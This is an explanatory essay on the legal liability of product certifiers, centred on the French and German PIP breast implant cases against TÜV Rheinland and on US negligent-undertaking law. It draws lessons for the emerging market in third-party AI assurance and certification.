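# Legal liability of product certifiers and what it means for an AI assurance market

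## What does a certifier do, and what must a victim prove against one?

A certifier is a body, usually private and paid by the maker, that examines a product or a firm and attests that it meets a standard. Certifiers vouch for boilers, gas furnaces, aircraft, breast implants and, lately, the companies that build artificial intelligence. When a certified product injures someone and the maker is bankrupt, the victim may sue the certifier instead. The court must then decide whether a company that neither made nor sold the product, and never dealt with the victim, has to pay for harm that a better examination might have prevented. Governments and AI companies are now building a market in such examinations for AI, so court rulings on boilers and implants bear on how carefully the new certifiers will work.

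### The chain from standard to user

A standard-setter writes the standard, and an accreditor checks that the certifier is competent and independent. The certifier examines the product, or the maker's procedures, against the standard, and the maker sells the product to the user. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "certification" only for an attestation by an outsider. When the maker vouches for its own goods, the primer calls this a supplier's declaration of conformity, which generally suits products whose failure would do little harm.

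The European Union has written this chain into law. According to *Standards, Certification, and Accreditation*, the European Committee for Standardisation writes voluntary standards, most makers check their own products against the legal safety requirements, and only sensitive products need an outside examination. A notified body, which is a certifier designated by a member state, does that examination before the product carries the CE mark.

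One organisation can hold several of these positions. Rawie's *Economics of the Product Certification Industry* (1980), a study for the US National Bureau of Standards, found that many American certifiers also wrote the standards they tested against. Some did no testing and relied on outside laboratories, or on the manufacturer's own tests with periodic checks. Who wrote the standard can matter a good deal after an accident. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. A certifier could apply it perfectly and still pass a pot that starts a fire, and the victim's complaint would then be against whoever wrote or chose the standard.

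The maker hires and pays the certifier. The certificate exists largely to protect the user, who pays only the seller and often does not know who the certifier is. Makers buy certificates because a regulator, an insurer or a large customer demands one, or, as Rawie noted, to have something to show a court if a buyer sues. Such a maker may want the certificate more than the scrutiny. Rawie said economists should study whether makers "shop around" for the most lenient certifier. Glinski and Rott (2018), in *The Role and Liability of Certification Organisations in Transnational Value Chains*, see legal liability as a counterweight, because it gives the certifier a reason to disappoint the client who pays it.

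### What the certifier examines

The word "certified" can mean very different amounts of work, and a certifier can often defend itself by showing that it never promised to do the check that would have found the fault.

In a product test, a laboratory measures a sample by a set method, and the result holds only for that sample. As Rawie pointed out, certifying a model does not prove that anyone tested the particular unit that hurt someone. In a design review, the certifier studies the maker's technical file and judges whether a product built that way would meet the standard. This does not protect against a maker who builds something else. In a management-system audit, the auditor checks a firm's procedures and records, such as whether the factory has a written process for controlling its materials and whether the records show that staff follow it. Audits under ISO 9001, the common quality-management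 standard, work like this, and an auditor can do one competently without testing any products.

In surveillance, the certifier repeats some of its checks after issuing the certificate. Carnahan and Phelps describe the American rules for radio transmitters, which require private certifiers to take samples from the supplier or the marketplace and report the results to the regulator every year. A manufacturer can tamper more easily with a sample it provides than with one taken from a shop.

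A single contract can cover several kinds of examination. Glinski and Rott explain that under the EU's former medical-device directive, the notified body for a high-risk device audited the maker's quality system, examined the design file and then carried out periodic inspections. The women who sued over breast implants made by the French company PIP challenged the inspections, because the certified design was sound. A court therefore has to determine what the certifier agreed to do before it can decide whether the certifier did it badly. For example, a laboratory that agreed to test one prototype was not careless merely because it never visited the factory.

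### Certifying AI

AI assurance means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems, or their developers, so that others can rely on claims about them. The same chain of standards, accreditors and certifiers is forming here. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and UKAS, the British national accreditation body, has been accrediting firms to certify against it. The accreditation follows the rules for management-system certifiers, so a certificate covers a company's procedures and is not a test of any model. Recent American laws and bills call an officially designated or licensed private assessor of AI an independent verification organization. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 500 companies in the British AI assurance market and put its value at about £1 billion in 2024.

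Buyers and the public have little means of telling a good AI certificate from a poor one, because much of what an assessor examines is confidential, including training data, the model's inner workings and the developer's governance records. The UK government reported that assessors themselves often struggle to get access. It called the quality of the services on sale "currently unclear" and found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. Technical standards are still in development, so two certificates may use different criteria for passing. Certificates also go out of date quickly as developers update their models or connect them to new tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, recommends continuing assessment to address this. The proposal has four assurance levels, based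 on how much the auditor verifies directly and how much it takes on trust. It also argues that, without credible audits, a less cautious company can make the same safety claims as a responsible one at lower expense. The same reasoning applies to assessors, since buyers who cannot tell how rigorous an assessment is have little reason to pay more for a rigorous one.

### The routes to liability

A victim would rarely pursue the certifier if the maker were solvent, because she can usually hold the maker strictly liable, meaning liable for harm whether or not it was careless. She has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) places this liability on a list of "economic operators" that does not include certifiers. The directive covers products that reach the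 market after 9 December 2026 and, according to the European Parliament's summary, extends to software. Manufacturers of products and components are liable first. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, Conventus Law explains, the claim runs to the importer, failing that to the manufacturer's authorised representative, and failing that to the fulfilment firm.

A victim might be able to argue that a certifier is a producer. The definition of a producer in a Mondaq comparative guide includes anyone who poses as the producer by putting a name or trademark on the product. A certifier's mark is also on the product, but it is a claim to have examined it, which is quite different from claiming to have made it.

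Clark (1965), in *Potential Liability of Non-Manufacturer Certifiers of Quality*, argued against holding certifiers strictly liable. He reasoned that a product failure means something went wrong in the maker's materials or methods, even if nobody was careless. The certifier did not make the product, so it has done nothing wrong unless it was negligent. Clark allowed an exception for a defect so obvious that any certification was clearly wrong. The certifier's mark also helps to sell the product, much as the maker's advertising does, which could be a reason for strict liability. Clark accepted that the mark has this effect, but used it to argue that certifiers should be liable when they are negligent.

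**Contract.** The victim usually has no contract with the certifier, whose client is the maker. English and American courts long treated this lack of "privity" as a bar to claims, even where the claimant had suffered physical injury. German courts can read a contract as protecting third parties if its purpose and good faith call for it, even against the wishes of the party who would have to pay. They applied this doctrine to an architect who reported on the condition of a house for its seller, knowing that buyers would see the report, but had never inspected the defective roof. Glinski and Rott regard the doctrine as closer in substance to tort, the law of civil wrongs, than to contract.

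**Negligence** is the main basis for suing a certifier in common-law countries. The victim must prove that the certifier owed her a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming a particular person or group), that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury is one the law compensates.

Much of the argument is about duty, because a careless certifier fails to notice a danger that somebody else created, rather than creating one as a careless driver does. Under § 823(1) of the German Civil Code, such a failure can lead to liability only if the defendant had a duty to act, which normally comes from carrying on a risky activity or controlling a source of risk. Glinski and Rott note that certifiers do not create the risk, so their duty has to come from their job of looking for it. The classic English test requires that the harm was foreseeable,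 that the parties were in a sufficiently close relationship, and that a duty would be "fair, just and reasonable". English judges also speak of an assumption of responsibility by someone who undertakes to use a special skill for others, and American courts have a comparable rule on negligent undertaking.

A victim has a stronger case against a certifier when the certificate has a basis in public law than when it is wholly voluntary. The English Court of Appeal held an inspector liable for passing an unsafe aircraft because his work was part of a system of controls meant to protect passengers and the public. German courts reached a similar view of the experts who inspect cars, and thought it irrelevant that the car owner pays for the inspection. In Germany, however, the state pays the damages because the experts exercise a public office.

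The victim must prove both that the certifier was careless and that the carelessness caused her harm. To prove causation, she must show that a proper examination would have revealed the defect, that the certifier would then have refused or withdrawn the certificate, and that the product would never have reached her. A dishonest maker complicates every step, because it might have fooled a careful certifier as well.

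A claim of **misrepresentation** alleges that the certificate was false, that the certifier was careless in issuing it, and that somebody relied on it. Reliance can be hard to prove, since few patients ever see the certificate for an implant. Section 311 of the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, eases this difficulty in cases of physical harm. The person who relies on the certificate need not be the person who gets hurt, provided the certifier should have expected that others would be in danger, so a surgeon's reliance might support a patient's claim. In 1965 Clark could find no case that went far enough to make testing companies liable to buyers at large for misrepresentation, though he thought reason supported such liability.

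**Breach of a protective statute.** Under § 823(2) of the German Civil Code, a person who breaches a law meant to protect the victim must pay for the harm. The victim must identify a provision that places duties on the certifier and persuade the court that it is meant to protect people like her rather than to help manufacturers bring their goods up to standard. A certifier that did everything the provision required is not liable under § 823(2), even if the provision required very little.

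### Bodily injury and pure economic loss

A claim against a certifier is harder to win when the claimant has suffered only pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property. A distributor left with a warehouse of implants it cannot sell has a pure economic loss. A patient who needs an operation to remove a faulty implant does not, because her medical bills follow from a bodily injury.

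Under the *Restatement*, a victim who suffers physical harm need only show that the reliance and injury were foreseeable. For financial loss, section 552 limits claims to the people, or class of people, the defendant meant to guide with the information, and to the kind of transaction it was meant to influence. Clark illustrates this limit with two New York decisions. In *Glanzer v. Shepherd* (1922), a public weigher who certified the wrong weight for a quantity of beans was liable to the buyer, to whom he had sent the certificate. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants were not liable in negligence to a lender who had relied on their audit, because an indeterminate number of others might have relied on it too.

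The usual justification is the scale of the possible harm. A boiler can injure only the people near it, so the harm is roughly proportional to the force someone carelessly released, whereas one false balance sheet can mislead any number of lenders for any sum. Clark objected that physical harm can be enormous too. He imagined a tester approving a toothpaste that is really an acid and dissolves ten thousand people's teeth. He proposed using the ordinary rules on causation to limit how much a certifier pays, rather than excusing it from liability altogether.

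Certificates for mass-produced goods are more like the toothpaste than the boiler, so the argument from scale is weaker for product certifiers than for accountants. Courts have kept the distinction anyway. The English judges in the aircraft case set apart claims involving only economic interests, and German tort law restricts claims for pure economic loss so tightly that they became the main use of the contract that protects third parties.

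## Was the certifier of the PIP breast implants liable?

French courts have held TÜV Rheinland, the German company that certified the PIP implants, liable for missing signs that the maker was filling them with the wrong silicone. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim over the same inspections in 2017. In 2020 it ruled that German law allows such claims if the patient can prove that TÜV broke its duties. Courts in both countries applied the same EU directive but reached different results, largely because they had different evidence about which documents the inspectors had seen.

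### The fraud and the inspections

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French firm that sold breast implants around the world. It hired TÜV Rheinland as its notified body under Directive 93/42, the EU's medical-device law at the time. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, gives the dates in its ruling *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. The EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, so TÜV had to examine the design as well. PIP submitted the design file for its silicone implants on 25 February 2004, and TÜV certified it on 15 March. The file specified a gel made by Nusil, an American supplier.

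By then PIP had been cheating for more than a year. French criminal investigators found that it had been using a different gel since October 2002. Hielard and Taix (2018) described this gel as industrial-grade silicone, cheaper and more dangerous to women than the medical kind.

PIP hid the switch from inspectors. According to *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the firm changed its production process before each regular inspection and showed the inspectors only paperwork for the approved gel. Employees also deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the computerised purchasing records. They left the entries for the approved Nusil gel, and those entries later became the main evidence against TÜV.

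Annex II of the directive tasked TÜV with an audit, a design review and periodic inspections. It also allowed TÜV to make unannounced visits and run tests, but TÜV did neither in the decade to 2008. The German judgment lists eight visits between November 1998 and March 2006, all of which PIP knew about in advance. TÜV told the French courts that it had carried out thirteen audits, one every eleven and a half months on average. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), auditors from an affiliate, TÜV Rheinland France, carried out or took part in all the certification and surveillance audits.

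The French medical-device regulator uncovered the fraud when it inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained the wrong gel. TÜV suspended its certificates, and PIP went into liquidation on 30 March. The implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the French health ministry and several foreign authorities advised women to have them removed as a precaution. The reinsurer Gen Re estimated that there were more than 400,000 potential claimants worldwide.

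PIP could not pay the compensation. The lawyer for a victims' association told the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin that it would total an estimated €6 billion, assuming €15,000 for each of 400,000 women. A French court capped the cover from PIP's insurer, Allianz, at €3 million, according to the same newspaper. That is €7.50 per woman. The policy also covered only harm in France, and Neumann's *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“* explains that EU judges declined in 2020 to treat this limit as unlawful discrimination. That left TÜV as the obvious defendant.

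### What the EU directive required of TÜV

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany on 1 December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000 for her suffering, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected the claim. They held that the purpose of TÜV's work was not to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the directive required.

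The answer came in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). The court began with the inspections. Annex II obliged a notified body to visit the manufacturer's premises when it assessed the quality system, and to carry out periodic inspections afterwards. It permitted surprise visits and product tests without demanding them. A notified body therefore had no general duty to inspect unannounced, to test devices or to read the manufacturer's business records. (The European Commission called for surprise visits in 2013, too late to affect these cases.)

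Several parties argued that the notified body was free to decide whether to use these powers. The court agreed that it had some discretion, because the directive required it to be independent and scientifically competent. But the directive also required a notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if it found that the manufacturer no longer met the requirements and had not corrected the problem. That obligation would be meaningless if the notified body were free to ignore evidence of a problem. The court concluded that once there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate can remain in force.

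The court did not specify how strong the evidence has to be, or how hard a notified body must look for it. Most of the later argument in France was about those two points.

The directive's preamble refers to the safety of patients, users and third parties, and the court held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who ultimately receive the device. This ruling contradicted the German lower courts and helped later claimants who had to show that TÜV had broken a law meant to protect them.

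The directive's aim of protecting patients did not in itself entitle them to damages. The court had held in an earlier case, *Paul* (2004), that a directive can impose supervisory duties partly for the benefit of injured people without giving them a right to compensation when the supervisor fails. Directive 93/42 did not mention the civil liability of notified bodies. It required them to carry liability insurance, but the court thought this was not enough to imply that patients could sue. EU product liability law allowed national claims based on fault. German law therefore determined whether Schmitt could recover damages, though national courts may not treat a claim based on EU law less favourably than a similar domestic claim or make it practically impossible to win.

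### The German cases

Schmitt lost in June 2017. The Bundesgerichtshof held that TÜV had received no warning before December 2008 and so had no duty to do more than it did. The court rejected each alleged warning. An American regulator had issued one about PIP's implants in 2001, but it concerned saline implants, and TÜV learned of it only in 2011. A British report from December 2000 was about alternative fillings such as soya oil and did not question PIP's reliability. Schmitt's lawyers also argued that the product itself was a warning, because silicone implants were in the highest risk class and a dishonest maker could easily swap the gel without anyone noticing. The judges replied that this danger was abstract and that the *Schmitt* judgment required evidence of an actual problem.

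Schmitt's lawyers told the Federal Court that the American warning had been on the regulator's website since 2001, but this came too late because the court does not consider new facts. They also relied on a French regulator's report which, they said, showed that PIP had needed special monitoring from 2002. The judges disregarded the report because the lawyers had filed it in the lower court without explaining what it proved. Since Schmitt had not shown a breach, the court did not decide whether a patient could ever sue a notified body.

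The Bundesgerichtshof ruled on the certifier's liability in February 2020, in *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020). A health insurer had paid for 26 women to have operations on their PIP implants and sought to recover €50,287.15 from TÜV, the certifier. The appeal court in Nuremberg had dismissed the claim without considering whether TÜV was careless, because it thought German law gave patients no claim even if it was.

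The Federal Court agreed with the Nuremberg court that TÜV's contract with PIP did not protect the patients as third parties. PIP had hired TÜV to get its products onto the market and had no interest in extending the contract's protection to patients. The women had not relied on TÜV's work when choosing their implants, since it was invisible to them. The judges added that the CE mark was not a special seal of quality, because every device of this class had to carry it.

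The court disagreed with the Nuremberg court on tort. It held that the German rules implementing the directive are a protective statute under § 823(2) of the Civil Code, so a patient can claim damages from a notified body that breaks them. The judges relied on the notified body's role. In the European system it takes the place of a public authority that would otherwise approve the product, and in Germany the state can be liable when such an authority is careless. They saw no good reason for a private body to be less liable. The maker's insolvency was not a sufficient reason for allowing the claim, because any creditor runs that risk.

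They also considered the legal risks a certifier faces. If it is too strict, the manufacturer can sue it for breach of contract. If patients could not sue it for being too lax, all of the legal pressure would come from the manufacturer, and that could undermine the purpose of the inspections.

The 2020 ruling left open whether TÜV had been negligent. The insurer alleged that TÜV had failed to clear up irregularities at PIP dating from 1996, and had not reacted to further problems found in 2001 and between 2004 and 2007. TÜV denied the allegations. The Federal Court assumed they were true to settle the legal question, then sent the case back to the Nuremberg court to determine whether TÜV had broken its duties and whether that had caused the harm. The Nuremberg court might also have to establish whether the implants had been sold or fitted in Germany, because the German statute covers only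 those.

### The French cases

The French litigation began in the commercial court at Toulon, which held TÜV and its French affiliate liable in November 2013. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a law firm's summary, reports that the judges thought a notified body takes on a public duty and guarantees that the product meets a European safety standard. They criticised TÜV for never making a surprise visit, and for failing to compare the amount of gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made. TÜV had to pay €3,400 to each of about 1,700 women while experts assessed their losses, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that it paid out €5.8 million.

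*Schmitt* later weakened part of this reasoning by holding that a notified body does not guarantee the product and does not have to make unannounced visits unless something is wrong. It did not affect the comparison of gel and implants.

In July 2015 the court of appeal in Aix-en-Provence reversed the Toulon judgment and found that TÜV had met its obligations. Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018) reported that the women would have had to pay the money back under that ruling. In October 2018, however, France's highest civil court overturned it and ordered a new hearing in Paris. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*, the decisive point was that TÜV had said it checked PIP's records of raw materials. It should therefore have investigated further, and might then have discovered that the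 amount of Nusil gel did not match the number of implants sold.

A second, much larger case had meanwhile started in Toulon. In January 2017 the commercial court there ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 claimants in 14 countries, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. Paying all of them would cost €60 million. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV liable, which it described as the first such finding by any court of appeal (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021).

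The appeal courts disagreed that year. After Paris found TÜV liable in May, TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the judgment contradicted the one Versailles had issued in January. On 25 May 2023, France's highest civil court ruled on appeals from Aix, Paris and Versailles in four decisions. It upheld the findings from Aix and Paris that TÜV had been at fault, but sent parts of the litigation to the court of appeal in Lyon.

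| Court | Date | Outcome | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toulon commercial court | November 2013 | TÜV liable | €3,400 each in advance to about 1,700 women; €5.8 million paid |
| Aix court of appeal | July 2015 | TÜV not liable | Women would have had to repay |
| Toulon commercial court | January 2017 | TÜV liable | €3,000 for each claimant |
| EU Court of Justice | February 2017 | No general duty to make surprise visits; duty to act on evidence | None |
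| German Federal Court of Justice | June 2017 | Schmitt's claim dismissed | €40,000 claimed, nothing awarded |
| French Cour de cassation | October 2018 | Aix judgment of 2015 overturned, new hearing in Paris | None |
| German Federal Court of Justice | February 2020 | Tort claim possible, case returned to Nuremberg | €50,287.15 claimed |
| Versailles court of appeal | January 2021 | In TÜV's favour, according to its lawyer | None |
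| Aix court of appeal | February 2021 | TÜV liable | Compensation for women and distributors, set aside in 2023 |
| Paris court of appeal | May 2021 | TÜV liable from September 2006 to April 2010 | Up to €6,000 each in advance for moral harm and anxiety |
| French Cour de cassation | February and April 2023 | Claimants whose claims were inadmissible stay excluded | None |
| French Cour de cassation | 25 May 2023 | Findings of fault upheld, parts sent to Lyon | Most Paris awards stand |
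| French Cour de cassation | January and June 2024 | Certifier can be liable for not making inspections that the facts called for | None |

### The missing gel purchases

Nusil was the only approved source of gel for PIP's silicone implants. PIP's purchases of Nusil gel dropped sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none. Yet that year it made about 20,000 silicone implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP's own books recorded its purchases of the approved gel, so checking them could have revealed a problem without anyone finding the industrial silicone.

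TÜV answered that the gap was much harder to see than it sounds. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel among all of PIP's raw materials, which included seven other Nusil gels. The auditor would then have had to separate the silicone implants from PIP's other models, work out how much gel they needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV argued that this goes well beyond a normal audit, which relies on samples. It also thought the French judges' reasoning was circular, because under *Schmitt* a notified body has to read business records only when it already has evidence of a problem, and here the evidence was in those records.

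TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009, and TÜV staff had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. The Cour de cassation therefore found TÜV at fault for missing what was in documents it had chosen to examine, and did not have to hold that every notified body must ask for such documents.

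TÜV's objection has some merit for the years in which PIP merely bought less gel than before, since a manufacturer can draw on its stocks for a while. It is weak for 2004, when production was high and PIP bought no gel. A large stockpile could perhaps have explained this, but the auditors would have had to ask about it. The Aix judges noted that the auditors could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

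An awkward consequence of this reasoning is that a certifier may be able to say it had no warning if it never asks for purchase orders, whereas reading them makes it responsible for noticing what they show.

The Paris judges also relied on other signs, and the Cour de cassation accepted their reasoning. The auditors had repeatedly found serious shortcomings in how PIP sterilised its implants and how it handled complaints and reports of harm to patients. They had also been unable to check a complaints database that PIP set up in February 2006. TÜV replied that none of this concerned the gel and that PIP had corrected each fault. The Paris court thought so many faults had accumulated that correcting them one by one was no longer adequate. In its view, TÜV should have made an unannounced visit by 1 September 2006.

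It also held the French affiliate liable in its own right, although the affiliate argued that only the notified body could decide whether to keep a certificate in force. The affiliate's auditors had signed nearly all the final reports, played down the problems they found and recommended that PIP keep its certification. The affiliate had also grown steadily closer to PIP. It managed the commercial relationship between PIP and TÜV in Germany and set the fee that PIP paid for its certification.

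### The defence that TÜV was a victim

TÜV has always argued that PIP deceived it like everyone else, and the criminal courts agreed. They convicted PIP's managers of fraud and found that TÜV was one of the victims, a decision that became final in 2018. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that PIP systematically concealed any trace of the other gel, and that TÜV's job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. *Schmitt* supports the second point, at least until there is evidence of a problem.

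But a company can be defrauded and still have been careless in failing to notice. The Toulon court had already held in 2013 that TÜV was liable whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. This seems right in principle. Outside inspections exist partly because some makers lie, and if a lie were a complete defence, the certifier would escape liability in many of the cases where patients most need it to be careful.

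The fraud still mattered as evidence of what a careful inspector could have found. In Germany it helped TÜV, because the judges accepted that PIP's deception had left no visible signs. The French judges examined the deception more closely and found it less thorough. Employees hid the drums of industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming. They deleted the incriminating purchases from the database but didn't invent purchases of Nusil gel to replace them.

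TÜV had a better argument about ruptures. The lower courts had said that complaints about burst implants should have alerted it, but TÜV cited a report by the French health authorities that put the cumulative rupture rate for PIP's silicone implants at around 0.04 per cent between 2002 and 2007, in line with other makers' implants. The rate rose only at the end of 2009. If these figures are right, TÜV had little warning from ruptures during most of the fraud. The Cour de cassation did not decide the point, because the gel purchases were enough to support the finding of fault.

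### Causation

Causation was fairly easy to prove here because PIP's employees needed notice to hide the gel. The French courts therefore concluded that inspectors who arrived unannounced would have found the drums and the orders for them.

TÜV objected that inspectors on a surprise visit follow up a particular concern rather than search the premises as police would, so if the concern was sterilisation or complaints, they might never have gone near the gel. This is a reasonable criticism of part of the Paris judgment, but it does not apply to a visit prompted by the missing purchases, because those inspectors would have gone straight to the gel store. The high court accepted the finding regardless.

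The courts had more trouble deciding when TÜV's liability began. TÜV's carelessness can only have caused harm from the date when a careful auditor would have discovered the fraud. The Aix court ordered compensation for implants that carried the CE mark from April 2001, even though it found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have spotted it at the November 2004 audit. The Cour de cassation set the award aside because of this contradiction. On that reasoning, a woman who received her implants in 2003 may have no claim against TÜV even if they contained industrial silicone.

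The Paris court made the opposite mistake by starting TÜV's liability too late, on 1 September 2006, although it had found that the auditors could see the missing purchases before then. J&D Medicals, a Bulgarian distributor, challenged this date, and the Cour de cassation agreed. But it overturned the judgment only for that company, so the later date still applied to the women in the Paris case.

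Many of those women lived in Venezuela, and others in Colombia. TÜV argued that it owed them nothing, because the CE mark only gives access to the European market and their own governments had decided whether to admit the implants. The judges replied that the mark gives users confidence outside Europe too, and that PIP's contracts with its exclusive distributors listed it as a feature of the product. When the French regulator raised the alarm in 2010, authorities in Colombia, Brazil and Mexico issued warnings, suspended sales or advised distributors to stop selling. The judges inferred from this that if TÜV had acted in 2006, sales in those countries would have ended then.

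Germany's Bundesgerichtshof thought the CE mark gave patients no special reason for trust, while the French judges treated the trust it inspired as part of the causal chain. The German court made that remark about contract, though, and still allowed a claim in tort.

### Who could recover, and for what

The Paris court awarded most of the women whose claims succeeded €3,000 for anxiety and another €3,000 for moral harm, as advances on their final damages. TÜV objected that PIP had used the wrong gel in only part of its production, so some of these women did not have defective implants. It also argued that each woman should have to prove her own distress with medical or other evidence, and that the two awards compensated the same harm twice.

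The Cour de cassation rejected all of this. Health authorities had told every woman with PIP implants to have regular check-ups and, in some countries, to have the implants removed even without symptoms. Each woman therefore lived with uncertainty about her health, and the court required no further proof of anxiety. The moral harm was separate, because it came from learning that PIP had committed a fraud involving the implants in her body.

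Many other claimants got nothing. The courts in Versailles and Aix declared some claims inadmissible, and the high court dismissed those claimants' appeals in February and April 2023, so they can never recover damages from TÜV. The Paris court also rejected a large share of the claims before it.

Distributors could recover in France as well, although their losses were purely economic. J&D Aestheticals, a Romanian company, received an advance of €3,000 for damage to its reputation. TÜV argued that PIP's fraud, not TÜV's negligence, had caused this damage. The court answered that J&D Aestheticals began selling the implants in 2008 and would not have done so if TÜV had acted in 2006. J&D Medicals received €10,000 towards the damage to its reputation, unpaid bills and the expense of withdrawing the implants.

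French law makes this easier than English or German law would. The Civil Code article the courts applied requires anyone whose fault causes damage to pay for it, and does not distinguish financial loss from injury. The German ruling of 2020 rests on a statute meant to protect patients' health, so a German distributor would probably find the ruling much harder to use. The health insurer in that case was not an exception, because it was pursuing claims it had taken over from the injured women.

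### Why the German and French results differed

In Schmitt's case, both sides accepted that TÜV did not regularly look at PIP's business records. In the French cases, the judges had statements from the auditors saying they checked purchasing. This difference was crucial under the EU ruling, because an inspector who has not seen the records and has no other warning does not have to ask for them.

The French judges knew about the statements because they had the results of a criminal investigation into PIP. Schmitt had lost her first appeal by January 2014, and the evidence her lawyers offered to the Federal Court three years later came too late. The date of her operation does not explain the result, because she received her implants in December 2008, after both of the dates by which French courts thought TÜV should have acted. If the German judges had received the French evidence in time, they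 might well have found a breach.

National law also mattered, but less than it first seems. French courts could go straight to the question of fault, while German claimants first had to show that TÜV owed patients a duty. Some German courts stopped at that question and never examined the inspections closely. The 2020 ruling removed that obstacle for patients. The Aix judges had cleared TÜV under French law in 2015, so the disagreement was not simply between two countries.

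### What is settled

The rulings of May 2023 settled that TÜV was at fault but left much of the compensation undecided. In the Aix case, the high court expressly preserved the findings that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, and that its French affiliate was also liable. It left the court in Lyon to determine which of the more than 8,000 parties TÜV must compensate and for what period. Le Quotidien du Médecin emphasised the finding of fault, reporting that the French courts had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV Rheinland emphasised what remained open, calling the rulings "another step in the dispute" and stressing that the high court had overturned part or all of the appeal judgments.

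The high court upheld almost all of the Paris judgment, so the women who won there keep their advances. Only J&D Medicals' claim went to Lyon, and any judgment there can be appealed to the high court, as TÜV pointed out. In January and June 2024, the high court again held that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026) in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*.

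In Germany, Schmitt's defeat is final, and patients cannot rely on the contract between TÜV and PIP. They can sue in tort, but the Federal Court has never held that TÜV was careless.

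## When do American courts hold certifiers liable for injuries?

An American certifier can be liable to a person it has never dealt with if it took on the job of checking for a hazard and did it carelessly, and the hazard then injured that person. Courts have been more reluctant to impose liability on organisations that only write standards, although one, a swimming-pool trade association, had to pay $6.6 million.

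In the early twentieth century, courts usually rejected claims against certifiers by people who had no contract with them. *Liability of a Testing Company to Third Parties*, a Washington University Law Quarterly note from about 1963, treated a 1924 Illinois ruling as the leading case. An inspector had wrongly certified some second-hand rails as first-class, and the court held that a later buyer had no claim against him, no matter how negligent he had been. The note also reported that some testing companies printed disclaimers in their literature, and that none seemed to carry insurance against such claims.

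### The rule on negligent undertaking

Injured people now usually rely on section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which applies to anyone who undertakes a service for somebody else, paid or unpaid. The victim has to show that the defendant should have recognised the service as necessary to protect other people or their property, that it performed the service without reasonable care, and that physical harm resulted. She must also prove one of three links between the carelessness and the harm:

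- (a) the carelessness increased the risk of the harm;
- (b) the defendant had taken over a duty that its client owed to the victim; or
- (c) the harm happened because the client or the victim relied on the service.

Physical harm includes property damage. The victim need not have relied on the certificate herself, or even heard of the certifier, which helps people such as patients and tenants.

### Claims that courts have allowed

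In January 1963, Allen Hempstead was helping to fight a fire at an apartment building in Virginia when an extinguisher a co-worker was using exploded and injured him. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit testing company, had listed the maker's extinguishers in its published directory and let the maker attach UL's label. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), a federal case in Delaware, UL argued that it had no contract with Hempstead, and that it tested products against its standards without approving their designs. The judge thought this distinction was "straining at words". The county's fire code let the official who specified extinguishers for apartment buildings rely on a UL listing, so UL's approval had helped the maker sell this one.

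The judge had to predict what Virginia's courts would do, and found no earlier decision on a testing company's liability. He adopted section 324A and held that UL would be liable if Hempstead proved that UL had approved the design negligently and that this had caused his injury. He thought that carelessness by UL would have increased the risk, because Hempstead would have been safer if UL had been careful. This test favors victims, since almost any careless examination would meet it. If the judge had instead compared the risk with what it would have been without any examination, Hempstead would also have had to show that UL's approval helped to put the extinguisher in the building.

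In *Hempstead*, the court decided only that the case should go to trial. It assumed for that decision that UL had been negligent, which UL denied. UL also blamed the explosion on poor brazing at the factory rather than on the design, which could have been a good defence at trial against the claim that it had approved a bad design.

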